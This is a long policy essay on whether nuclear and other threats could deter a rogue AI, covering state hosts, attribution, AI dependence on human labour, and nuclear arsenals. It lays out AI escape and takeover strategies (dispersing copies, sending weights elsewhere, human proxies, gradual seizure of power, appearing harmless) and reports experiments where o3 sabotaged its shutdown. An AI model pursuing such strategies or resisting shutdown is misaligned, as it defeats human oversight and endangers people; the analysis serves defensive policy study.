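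A government might hope to destroy an enemy and escape retaliation by secretly giving terrorists a nuclear weapon. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) is the most systematic examination of whether that hope is realistic. Lieber and Press checked how often investigators identified those responsible for ordinary terrorist attacks over a decade.

The International Security policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* reports that 73% of attacks with many casualties were traced to the group responsible. Lieber and Press found that the figure was 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. They then argued that tracing a group to its sponsor would be easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. Only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear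 weapons or enough material to make them.

A government thinking of giving a terrorist group a bomb would therefore face a very high *r*. If investigators had a 97% chance of identifying the group and then a 95% chance of finding its sponsor, they would have about a 92% chance of doing both (0.97 × 0.95). The 95% is invented, but the overall chance stays high unless finding the sponsor is much harder than Lieber and Press believe.

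A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, welcomed the use of data because most earlier work had relied on deduction. But the data come from conventional attacks, and many terrorist groups want publicity and claim responsibility. A sponsor might also hope that lingering doubt would protect it. *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that Lieber and Press replied by imagining that Hezbollah had bombed Israel with weapons that Israel suspected came from Iran. They found it hard to believe that Israeli leaders would wait for complete proof.

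The threat to hosts also applies fairly well to a government that knowingly shelters an AI. The evidence might even be better in one respect, because servers may stay in the host country for months, drawing electricity throughout, whereas a bomb leaves the country that supplied it. If other governments traced the AI to a guarded state data centre, the host would find it hard to deny involvement.

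Some hosts might still accept the risk. After the September 11 attacks, the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan, refused to hand over bin Laden, and the United States drove them from power. An AI could offer its host much more than bin Laden could, such as new weapons or a rapidly growing economy. A threat to attack a host that had nuclear weapons would also be less credible.

An AI that could move easily would need only one willing host. Suppose 20 governments could shelter it, and threats gave each a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 would refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%. But if the AI gathered most of its copies in the one country willing to take it, it would lose much of the protection of dispersal, because other governments would know where to look and whom to hold responsible.

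Threats work much less well against hosts who don't know they are hosts. A university with hidden copies on its machines can't decide to expel them until it finds them, though a threat might still encourage it to look. The ISSF reviewer recalls that the political scientist Graham Allison asked in 2008 whether leaders would guard their nuclear weapons better if they expected to answer for any that were stolen. The same reasoning could support fines for data centres that fail to check who is using their servers.

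The punishment for carelessness would have to be much milder than for knowing help. A company that discovered an AI on its servers would have good reason to keep quiet if reporting it would ruin the company. Promising not to punish owners who report copies might help investigators find more of them than a harsher threat would.

A nuclear threat would make no sense against most hosts, because the United States can prosecute or fine the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. Nuclear threats would be relevant mainly to foreign governments that knowingly protected an AI and refused to give it up.

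The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) cautioned, in response to Lieber and Press, that nuclear terrorism is still a threat. Deterring governments from giving terrorists a bomb doesn't stop terrorists from stealing one. Similarly, an AI that found no government willing to sponsor it could still break into other people's computers.

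### Deciding whom to blame

A threat of retaliation requires officials to work out who attacked them, and an AI might make this difficult. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, called Robot Insurgency, in which RAND studied the problem. Vermeer, who wrote the study of HEMP, co-wrote the paper. In each exercise, participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security and had to recommend a response to the same scenario, a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

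The participants recommended very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues describe these responses as "mutually incompatible," so a government couldn't choose a compromise that would suit every possible attacker. For example, it might need China's help to remove an AI from Chinese computers, and retaliating against China would make that help very unlikely.

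The exercises started after an attack, so they don't test whether a threat could have prevented one. But they do suggest why an AI might not fear retaliation. If it expected officials to identify it correctly only one time in five, *r* could be no higher than 0.2, even if they could then always destroy something it valued. Lieber and Press's 97% is only weak evidence that officials would do better against an AI, since it describes human groups whose members and grievances were often already known to the police.

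Many participants thought the United States lacked the means to respond to such a cyberattack. They feared that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread through so many systems. RAND's designers had built that spread into the scenario, so the participants were judging a severe case, and their views are little evidence of how likely that case is.

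The participants wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, a detailed plan prepared before any crisis, and infrastructure that could better withstand an attack. Stronger infrastructure would limit the damage whether the attacker was China, terrorists or an AI, so it could help before officials knew which was responsible.

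## What else could be threatened that such an AI needs or wants?

An AI without cities could still lose its computers, its electricity, the materials it planned to use, or its existence. For a threat to any of these to deter the AI, it has to care about the loss, just as Russia has to care about losing Moscow. People also have to be able and willing to inflict the loss if the AI attacks, and to hold back if it doesn't. They could carry out most of these threats without nuclear weapons.

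### Computing power

An AI that needs many copies for its work would have reason to avoid losing most of them, even if it cared about no copy in particular. Suppose its plan would take one copy a million years. A million copies could finish in one year, but the 100,000 left after a 90% loss would need ten. If people had a 20% chance each year of finding and stopping the whole population, the delay would cut the AI's chance of surviving long enough to finish from 80% to about 11% (0.8^10). The loss would matter much less if nobody was looking for the AI, or if its plan needed only a few copies.

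People could threaten to take away the AI's computing power on any machine they can identify. The threat is easy to believe, because a cloud company can close an account with almost no harm to anyone else. But a company that discovered hostile copies would close the account whatever they did next, so the copies would gain nothing by behaving well. For the threat to deter an attack, people would have to let the AI keep some computing power on machines they could watch, and switch those machines off only if it attacked. Many governments would refuse, perhaps rightly, to leave a hostile AI running on those terms.

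### Electricity, chips and the people who supply them

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, the researcher whose estimates Karnofsky adapted, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to repair power lines and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. An AI capable of running a power station would still not be self-sufficient if it had no robots.

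Current AI is a long way from not needing humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how long it will take to get there. But Lee accepts Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain the current AI population. Nobody has yet mapped the whole supply chain to check that number.

Cotra argues that AI systems would destroy themselves if they wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient. Depending on people gives them much less reason to avoid seizing power than to avoid killing everyone, because in her view AI systems might control the world while people still did essential physical work.

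People could also use this dependence by refusing to supply the AI. Cutting off electricity would hurt it almost immediately, at least in data centres without generators. The AI would feel a cutoff of new chips more slowly because it could keep using its existing accelerators for years, so this would do more to limit its growth than to deter an imminent attack.

Chip production may be especially hard to take over. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. He argues that the workers know things nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable. She also expects AI to become better at working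 out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

A refusal to work is a weaker threat if some people would work for the AI anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a rogue AI that still needed human labour could pay people or companies, secretly influence leaders, or hack critical infrastructure. How much this would help depends on how many workers the AI needed. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces might be enough if the AI told them what to do. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world, for example at a mine in Chile that produces something the AI needs.

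Cotra warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people to keep it running, a small group of defectors or coerced people could do the work. Everyone else's refusal to help would then pose little threat to the AI.

### Materials and energy

An AI's goals might require large amounts of metal, land or energy. These are hard to threaten because people can't easily destroy them. Iron ore and sunlight would survive a nuclear war, so a patient AI might count only the factories as lost.

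Goldstein's bargaining model shows how this would affect a negotiation. In his example, war destroys a fifth of the resources, and any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than fighting. If the destroyed fifth consisted of things that only people use, such as houses and farmland, the AI would expect 50% from fighting and reject any smaller offer. People would still accept as little as 40%, so the range of deals better for both sides than war would shrink by half, to those giving the AI between 50% and 60%.

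Some goals would give people more leverage. An AI that wanted human customers or approval would lose them if people died or stopped cooperating. But people could use such a goal only if they knew about it, and Jervis's history shows that they have misjudged even human opponents. Goldstein expects an AI to be harder to understand than a human opponent, because its plans emerge from training and its developers have little insight into them.

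### The AI's own survival

Most goals give an AI some reason to keep running, which is why Goldstein expects AI systems to resist an off-switch. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes an AI that values survival only as a means to its goal from one that values survival for its own sake. The first kind would accept destruction if its goal no longer depended on its survival.

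*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that an AI prefers to continue only if it expects continuing to produce a better result, by its own standard, than stopping. It might not expect this if its task is finished or another system can take over.

Identical copies can usually take over from one another. Suppose an AI's project is worth 100 units to it, and replacing a lost copy uses up one unit. If one copy is destroyed, the AI loses only that unit, because another copy will finish the project. If the last copy is destroyed and no stored weights remain to restart it, the AI loses all 100. Threats against single copies would therefore achieve little. A threat against all of them would be serious, but people are unlikely to find every stored file.

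This reasoning assumes that the AI doesn't care which copy succeeds. A copy can leave curing a disease to another copy unless it wants to be the one that cures it. Philosophers call that kind of goal indexical, because it refers to whoever holds it. *How to Count AIs* notes that an AI's goals might be indexical even if it has the same weights as other copies. Each copy would then have a reason to protect its own survival, so people could threaten copies separately, or offer one safety in return for information about the rest.

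There is a little experimental evidence on this. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, instructed OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down. According to *How to Count AIs*, o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than the model itself. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

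*How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The result fits an AI that minds shutdown less when another copy exists, but a warning that a model will never run again might also prompt it to imitate stories about machines fighting for their lives. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews tests by Palisade, Anthropic and Apollo Research and concludes that the tests don't show a humanlike desire to stay alive. It also reports no confirmed cases of self-preserving behaviour outside controlled research.

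Developers might try to build an AI that doesn't want to survive. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. While it was too weak to do so, it would do best by pursuing another objective that people gave it. If it became powerful enough, it would switch itself off. Threatening to destroy this AI would be useless because it would want to be destroyed, but people would also have less need to threaten it.

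The proposal has its own dangers. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* mentions that an AI might blow up the world to shut itself down, or first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an AI that is rewarded for moving towards shutdown, treats those rewards as the goal itself, and stays on to keep collecting them.

### Threatening to wreck the industrial world

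Governments that couldn't find an AI's computers might threaten to destroy the power grids and chip factories it depended on. Nuclear weapons could do enormous damage to both, even though their effect on scattered servers is uncertain. An AI would have a great deal to lose until it was self-sufficient. But people need the same grids for water, food and medicine, so carrying out the threat would be close to suicide.

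An AI would have to judge whether people preferred ruin to giving in. Suppose people value the world as it is at 100 units, a world with its industry destroyed at 20, life under the AI's rule at 60, and extinction at zero. If they think there is a chance *e* that the AI will kill everyone once it has control, giving in is worth

60 × (1 − *e*).

This is less than 20 only if *e* is greater than two-thirds. With these invented numbers, people would carry out the threat against an AI they expected to kill them, but not against one they thought was more likely to let them live. An AI could exploit this by seizing power gradually, so that no single step seemed worth wrecking the world to prevent, or by promising to treat people well.

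A threat to destroy the power grid would lose its force once people had carried it out, because they would have less left to threaten and less to fight with. Cutting power to one region for a day would leave most of the grid available to threaten, but it would also give the AI a reason to buy generators.

A threat to destroy the world's chip factories would endanger countries that had no say in it. A government that planned such an attack would have to expect the countries that own the factories to resist.

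### Keeping AI unable to survive without people

One proposal is for developers and governments to keep AI dependent on human labour, so that it would stop running if humanity died. They could design data centres that need regular human intervention, delay handing critical infrastructure over to AI, and control where chips are made and used. The AI's shutdown would follow automatically, without anyone ordering retaliation, so deterrence wouldn't depend on whether the AI thought people were willing to destroy their own world.

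This protects people mainly against extinction. An AI could still attack if it expected enough people to survive and work for it, and it could force or trick them into doing so. It might also build data centres without the special features, or find people who would.

The protection would weaken as robots took over the maintenance. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. The protection might therefore last less than a decade on Cotra's forecast, or several decades on Lee's.

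Lee's doubts come partly from watching delivery robots. In about 2020 he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots carried lunches around a university campus. The robots worked well and he expected them to spread quickly, but six years later they were still not everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots will also be held back by clumsy hands and costly repairs. Cotra thinks their main weakness is the AI that controls them, which is improving fast. She also thinks highly intelligent AI could invent tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and never need many humanoid robots.

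Economic pressure works against the proposal to keep AI dependent on people. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can handle it, because that would be faster and cheaper. The proposal would mean giving up some of the profit from automation, and any country that refused to do so could remove the protection for everyone. Lee, however, expects people to keep doing the last 1 to 5% of many jobs for a long time, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If he is right, much of the dependence would last without a treaty.

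### An AI that expects to be destroyed anyway

None of these threats would restrain an AI that expected to lose everything whatever it did. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law pushes people and AI towards this position. Under current law, they say, each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would greatly harm both.

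Schelling contrasts a demand for unconditional surrender with a policy of unconditional extermination. According to the excerpt in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he noted that even when Germany, Italy and Japan could no longer win the Second World War, they could still increase the Allies' losses. Both sides therefore gained from ending the war if they could agree on terms, which is impossible under a policy of extermination.

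Schelling adds that the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. Similarly, the hidden copies in a dispersed AI population would have to obey an agreement that others had made for them, and people would need some way to check that they had.

### How a war could become total

If deterrence failed, both sides might still want to limit the war. The payoffs in Goldstein's coordination game, given here as shares of the disputed resources, show how much the two sides would have to trust each other to do so.

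| | People limit the war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI limits the war** | 0.4 each | AI 0, people 0.3 |
| **AI fights a total war** | AI 0.3, people 0 | 0.1 each |

Let *q* be the chance, in the AI's view, that people will hold back. Holding back then gives the AI an expected 0.4*q*. Fighting a total war gives it

0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.2*q*.

Holding back is better only if *q* is greater than one-half, and the same is true for people.

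Hostages help raise *q*, as American and Soviet cities did in the Cold War. An AI with no cities of its own couldn't easily predict what people would do after losing one of theirs, and it might assume the worst.

A lack of hostages could also change the payoffs, which Goldstein's game holds fixed. Suppose the damage from a total war fell almost entirely on things the AI didn't need. The AI might then get 0.45 instead of 0.3 by fighting a total war against people who held back. It would do better by fighting a total war whatever people did, because it would get 0.45 instead of 0.4 if they held back and 0.1 instead of zero if they didn't. People who understood this would also fight a total war, to get 0.1 instead of zero. Both sides would end up with 0.1, and trust wouldn't help unless the payoffs changed.

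### Goldstein's remedies and what they would cost

Goldstein suggests making AI more like a human opponent, partly by creating the targets it lacks. Each suggestion would give people something to threaten or an obvious limit to respect, but most would also give the AI something useful.

**Territory.** Goldstein suggests creating a physical state for AI systems in a place such as Antarctica. Its border would be an obvious place for both sides to stop. Its data centres would be countervalue targets with few people nearby, so a nuclear threat against them would be more credible. But AI systems could work there with little supervision and perhaps learn to survive without human help. People could reduce this danger at first by supplying the electricity and spare parts. Threatening the territory would also have little effect if the AI kept backups elsewhere.

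Goldstein takes the idea of a "price list" from the physicist Leo Szilard and imagines matching each human city to a computing cluster that people would destroy if an AI destroyed that city. Szilard's fictional work *The Voice of the Dolphins* shows how such a list might work between states. Russia names twelve American cities and says it will destroy one of them if American troops invade Iraq, after giving the residents four weeks to leave. The United States threatens to destroy two Russian cities for each one it loses. Russia replies that this would end with every city destroyed, and offers to accept the loss of one city of equal population instead.

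In Szilard's story, the threat works because the twelve listed cities want to avoid the war. Their lobbyists fill every hotel room in Washington, and the government withdraws its troops from the region. An AI whose copies shared the same goals would have no such lobby, because no copy would put its own cluster above the common plan. Four weeks' warning would also be enough time to move the copies elsewhere. No census could show which cluster was worth as much to an AI as Rochester is to Americans. For such a list to work, people would also have to accept in advance that they might lose a city and not escalate further.

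**A line between civilian and military AI.** Some AI systems would stay out of any war, and people would promise to spare them if the other AI systems spared human civilians. Keeping that promise would leave many capable systems running during a war with AI. New instructions could immediately turn a civilian copy into a military one, so people would need constant access to check what it was doing. The arrangement would restrain the fighting copies only if they cared what happened to the civilian ones.

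**Physical bodies.** Goldstein thinks humans and AIs might find it easier to agree on limits to weapons if both had bodies that weapons could harm. Threatening a robot body would deter an AI only if the AI couldn't copy itself out of it, so developers would have to prevent copying and lose one of the main commercial advantages of AI. If they failed to prevent it, they would have given the AI robots that could maintain power stations, which would speed up the loss of dependence on humans that Cotra describes.

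**Trade.** Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. People and AI systems could then make many small exchanges, and each side would lose future gains by attacking. Suppose trade adds 0.1 to each side's share as long as both hold back, and let *q* be the chance, in the AI's view, that people hold back. In the version of the game where the AI would otherwise always attack, holding back would now give it 0.5*q*, compared with 0.1 + 0.35*q* from a total war. It would do better by holding back if *q* were more than two-thirds.

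Property would also be more practical to threaten than most of the other targets. A court could freeze part of an AI's money and return it later, without harming anyone nearby. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which could hold several copies of an AI. It would be answerable for all its copies, so the law could govern them whether or not they cared about one another.

Letting an AI trade has a drawback, because an AI with money can rent servers and hire people to help it escape human control. Trade also protects people less as AI needs them less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that this balance may not exist with sufficiently intelligent, autonomous AI. If the AI could soon produce everything it bought from people, the extra 0.1 from trade would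 disappear, and it would again do better by attacking.

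## Does an AI with no homeland still have to disable nuclear arsenals?

A state that wants to use a lead in AI to dominate a nuclear-armed rival has to worry about the rival's missiles. Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons is about whether the leading state could find those missiles, stop their launch or shoot them down. An AI with no cities might not need to do any of this. It could leave every one of the rival's missile submarines at sea, because they would have few targets that mattered to the AI.

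Nuclear weapons could still matter to an AI with no homeland. It might work through a government that has cities to target, or it might need its own factories and armed forces, which would have physical locations.

### Why a state would have to disarm its rival

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed the case of states in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They expect AI to bring large economic and military advantages, but they argue that a state can't use these to impose its will on a rival that can still retaliate, at least on matters the rival cares about enough. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have little power to coerce it.

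Lalwani lists three ways to nullify a second strike:

1. destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, in what strategists call a splendid first strike;
2. disable the command and communications networks through which leaders order a launch; or
3. build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires.

Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But a defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. On land, Russia and China move some of their missiles on large trucks. AI could greatly shrink the area an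 attacker has to search, but the defender could respond with netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

Command networks may be more exposed, because AI could make hacking much more effective. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that usable weaknesses may already exist, but an attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. Each British nuclear-armed submarine carries a letter that may contain the prime minister's orders to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected the loss of the leadership.

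Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to destroy warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. The warheads fly among decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect defence against missiles wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb that agents had smuggled into the country.

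Both doubt that a president would act on a claim that AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, because nobody can rehearse the attack. They are less confident about a very rapid jump in AI ability. Rivals would see a new missile shield being built and have years to respond, but they might not notice that AI had suddenly become much better at interpreting existing satellite data.

### Could a large lead in AI be enough?

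Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more confident that a state could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead of a few years in superintelligence to the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, in which 292 people died on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He argues that the leading state could then destroy a rival's military power without suffering significant casualties.

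The Gulf War is good evidence that a modest technological lead can decide a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it couldn't have punished the coalition by destroying a city.

In a Lawfare essay, Goldstein and Salib reply that nuclear weapons are hard for AI to interfere with partly because they are simple. The weapons aren't connected to networks, so an AI can't hack them directly, although it might attack the systems that carry launch orders. States that felt threatened could also let more people order a launch or adopt automatic retaliation. A desperate state could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a large hidden stockpile on its own territory. Missile defences couldn't prevent this, because no missile would be launched. Goldstein and Salib argue that Aschenbrenner's conclusion is far from obvious, but they don't claim it is wrong.

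Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle to a disarming strike is its cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side with the interceptors will lose a spending race. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side with the missiles would lose instead. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating design, testing and paperwork.

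Present defences are very far from this. The United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. If interceptors succeed or fail independently, firing four at a missile would stop it about 96% of the time (1 − 0.45^4). But 44 interceptors would cover only 11 missiles, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63% (0.959^11). Pimpale thinks cheaper production could let a superpower afford about 100,000 interceptors in space.

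His argument is strongest against a defender that has no advanced AI, because a defender with similar AI could cut its own costs too. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that AI could also aid concealment, by running underwater drones that imitate missile submarines or feeding false images into a satellite system. He expects the advantage from AI to shift back and forth between the side that hides and the side that searches, so any lead would be short and hard to measure.

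*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that China could probably preserve its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. According to the post, Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might eventually lose its power without anyone destroying its arsenal.

### How far the chance of retaliation has to fall

Lalwani and Winter-Levy set such a high standard because the attacking state has cities of its own. In the first section's example, the state had an expected gain of 50 units and stood to lose 1,000 in retaliation. Attacking would pay only if the chance of retaliation, *r*, fell below

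50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05.

There is a second way to make the attack pay. If *r* stayed at 0.9, the attacker would be undeterred once its possible loss, *L*, fell below

50 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 56.

An attacker could also combine the two. Suppose the defender relies on ten submarines, any one of which could inflict the whole loss, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each. The table shows how well the attacker would have to do.

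| Attacker's possible loss (*L*) | *r* must fall below | Chance needed of destroying each submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 10% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 25% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 50% | 93.3% |
| Less than 50 | No limit | None |

Having less to lose makes little difference at first. An attacker with a tenth as much to lose as the original state would still need 93% confidence of destroying each submarine, which the sceptics think is far beyond anyone's ability. The requirement disappears only when *L* is very small, as it would be for an AI that nuclear weapons could barely hurt. An AI that they could hurt moderately would face much the same problem as a state.

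States can lower *L* too, to some extent. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that many academics see little point in destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker, but the American government has long considered losing two cities very different from losing 20. If a government valued each city at 50 units, a strike that left the enemy able to destroy only one would lower *L* to 50, making the attack worthwhile. Few governments would place so low a value on a city. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns that this could change once machines do most of the work, since governments would then have less practical reason to protect their civilians.

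Dispersal protects an AI in a different way from any attack on the arsenal. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. A state can make the force fail at an earlier hurdle by destroying submarines, hacking command networks to block the order to retaliate, or intercepting warheads with missile defences. Dispersal affects only the last hurdle, destroying the target, and it can keep *L* small even if every warhead arrives.

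Evidence that submarines are hard to find counts against Aschenbrenner's argument but not Shulman's. Winter-Levy cites a researcher who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. If that is right, no state is likely to disarm Russia or the United States soon. But the AI in Shulman's argument expects the war to happen and plans to rebuild afterwards, so it can assume that every submarine will fire.

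In an interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Lalwani and Winter-Levy whether a state with superintelligent AI could get around nuclear weapons by coercing its rivals in other ways. Winter-Levy thought new forms of competition might make this possible, but he expected deterrence to keep constraining states as long as their rivals could threaten to devastate "an adversary's cities." This is a good answer about states, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from an AI that has no cities and doesn't depend on anyone else's.

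In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader made much the same argument as Shulman, but added that the war had to destroy the AI's enemy completely. The author replied that this depends on how easily others can threaten what an agent values. An agent that cares mostly about the distant future and can rebuild itself needs a much smaller military lead before it will attack.

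The reader's condition is hard to meet, however. If a nuclear war killed most people but left hundreds of millions alive, the AI's surviving copies would have to rebuild while people hunted them and competed for the remaining machines. The AI would count that as a larger loss than the destroyed copies alone.

Goldstein and Salib's hidden stockpile needs no target, but it might not deter an AI that could survive without people. A nuclear winter does its worst damage by ruining harvests. It would also deprive an AI of solar power and any people it relied on, but an AI that didn't need people might consider this acceptable or even useful.

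### An AI that acts through a state

An AI could persuade or pay a government to fight for it. Patel's summary of the Shulman interview describes a scenario in which an AI offers technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate with it. The effect on deterrence would then depend on who makes the decisions.

If the country's leaders still decide whether to attack, other governments can deter them in the usual way, by threatening their cities. That threat would also constrain an AI that wanted to use the country's army, because it would have to convince the leaders that they could get away with an attack. The leaders would have all of Lalwani and Winter-Levy's reasons to doubt it. The AI would therefore still need to nullify the rival's second strike, or at least make the leaders believe it had.

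If the AI decides and the leaders only sign the orders, a threat to the country's cities may have little effect. Suppose the leaders would value the cities at 1,000 units, but the AI values them at 40 for their factories and workers. With *r* at 0.9, the AI's expected loss is 36, less than its expected gain of 50. Foreign governments might not realise this. They could keep making a threat that would have deterred the old leaders, and discover too late that it doesn't deter the AI. Officers and officials would still have families in those cities, so some might refuse to carry out the orders, at least until machines could replace them.

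An AI could also help a state make gains slowly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state that builds an overwhelming lead and then makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Meanwhile, the state would weaken its rival with deniable propaganda and sabotage. According to the post, the danger is that nobody can predict which demand will be too much, because leaders sometimes endure a great deal and sometimes react violently to a small provocation.

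According to the post, AI advisers would protect leaders from manipulation by a foreign AI. That seems reasonable if each country's AI is loyal to that country. But Karnofsky assumes that AI systems around the world work together against people, in which case the advisers might be helping with the manipulation.

A nuclear-armed state could protect an AI as well as expose it. Other governments would hesitate to bomb a data centre in the United States, whatever was running there. In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman raises the possibility that the United States might officially declare certain core computing infrastructure to be under its nuclear umbrella in wartime. If a hostile AI had secretly taken over some of those machines, this promise would protect it too, although the American government itself could still cut off the electricity.

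### Arsenals as a means of destroying AI

Even an AI that no threat could influence would have to deal with attempts to destroy it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists steps China might take if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. In order of severity, they range from cyberattacks and sabotage, through assassinations and conventional missile strikes, to tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions. He thinks China is much less likely to take the later steps.

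Delaney personally estimates about a 60% chance that China, if it expected to end up powerless, would take some action of this kind serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Most of that probability is for non-nuclear attacks, which he thinks could work because AI computing power is so centralised. The United States could respond by moving its AI projects to hardened underground data centres or training models across many sites, but this would take time and money.

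A developing AI would therefore be most vulnerable to attack while its weights were still confined to a few large data centres. To reduce the danger, it could send its weights elsewhere, wait for its developers to harden their data centres against foreign attack, or appear harmless so that nobody had a reason to attack it. Disabling a nuclear arsenal would be harder than any of these, and a failed attempt would attract more attention.

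This makes early strikes more useful to a government than late ones, but the evidence that an AI is dangerous would be weakest early on.

### The AI headquarters

Dispersed copies can do research, earn money and deceive people. To defeat everyone, they may also need large numbers of robots, drones and weapons. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky argues that AI systems would need at least one "AI headquarters," a property where they could safely run servers and factories and build military equipment. Such a headquarters would be a target, so an AI would have to give up some of the protection of being dispersed to become strong enough to win.

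We can use the deterrence condition to compare an AI's position at different stages. In the table, success is always worth 100 units to the AI, and the other numbers are invented.

| The AI's position | Chance of success (*p*) | Expected gain | *r* | *L* | Expected loss | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden copies only | 0.02 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | No |
| One headquarters with factories | 0.3 | 30 | 0.5 | 600 | 300 | No |
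| Several headquarters and weapons that deter people | 0.8 | 80 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | Yes |
| Hidden copies with a biological weapon | 0.5 | 50 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Yes |

The hidden copies hold back mostly because they would probably fail. The threat of retaliation adds little, so at this stage people's defences matter far more than their missiles. An arsenal would do most to deter an AI with a single headquarters, which has a real chance of success but also a great deal to lose in one place. Governments could destroy the headquarters as soon as they found it, without waiting for an attack, probably with conventional weapons.

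The biological weapon avoids the trade-off, because making it might take a laboratory rather than a chain of arms factories. It would suit an AI that could manage without people. But if the AI still needed tens of millions of workers, *L* would be far above 20 even if no one retaliated.

Karnofsky suggests several ways for an AI to get through the dangerous middle stage. One is to have human allies own the property, just as they might rent servers for it. This should work well for an office or a small workshop, but a plant that made thousands of armed drones would need deliveries, power and many employees, any of whom might talk.

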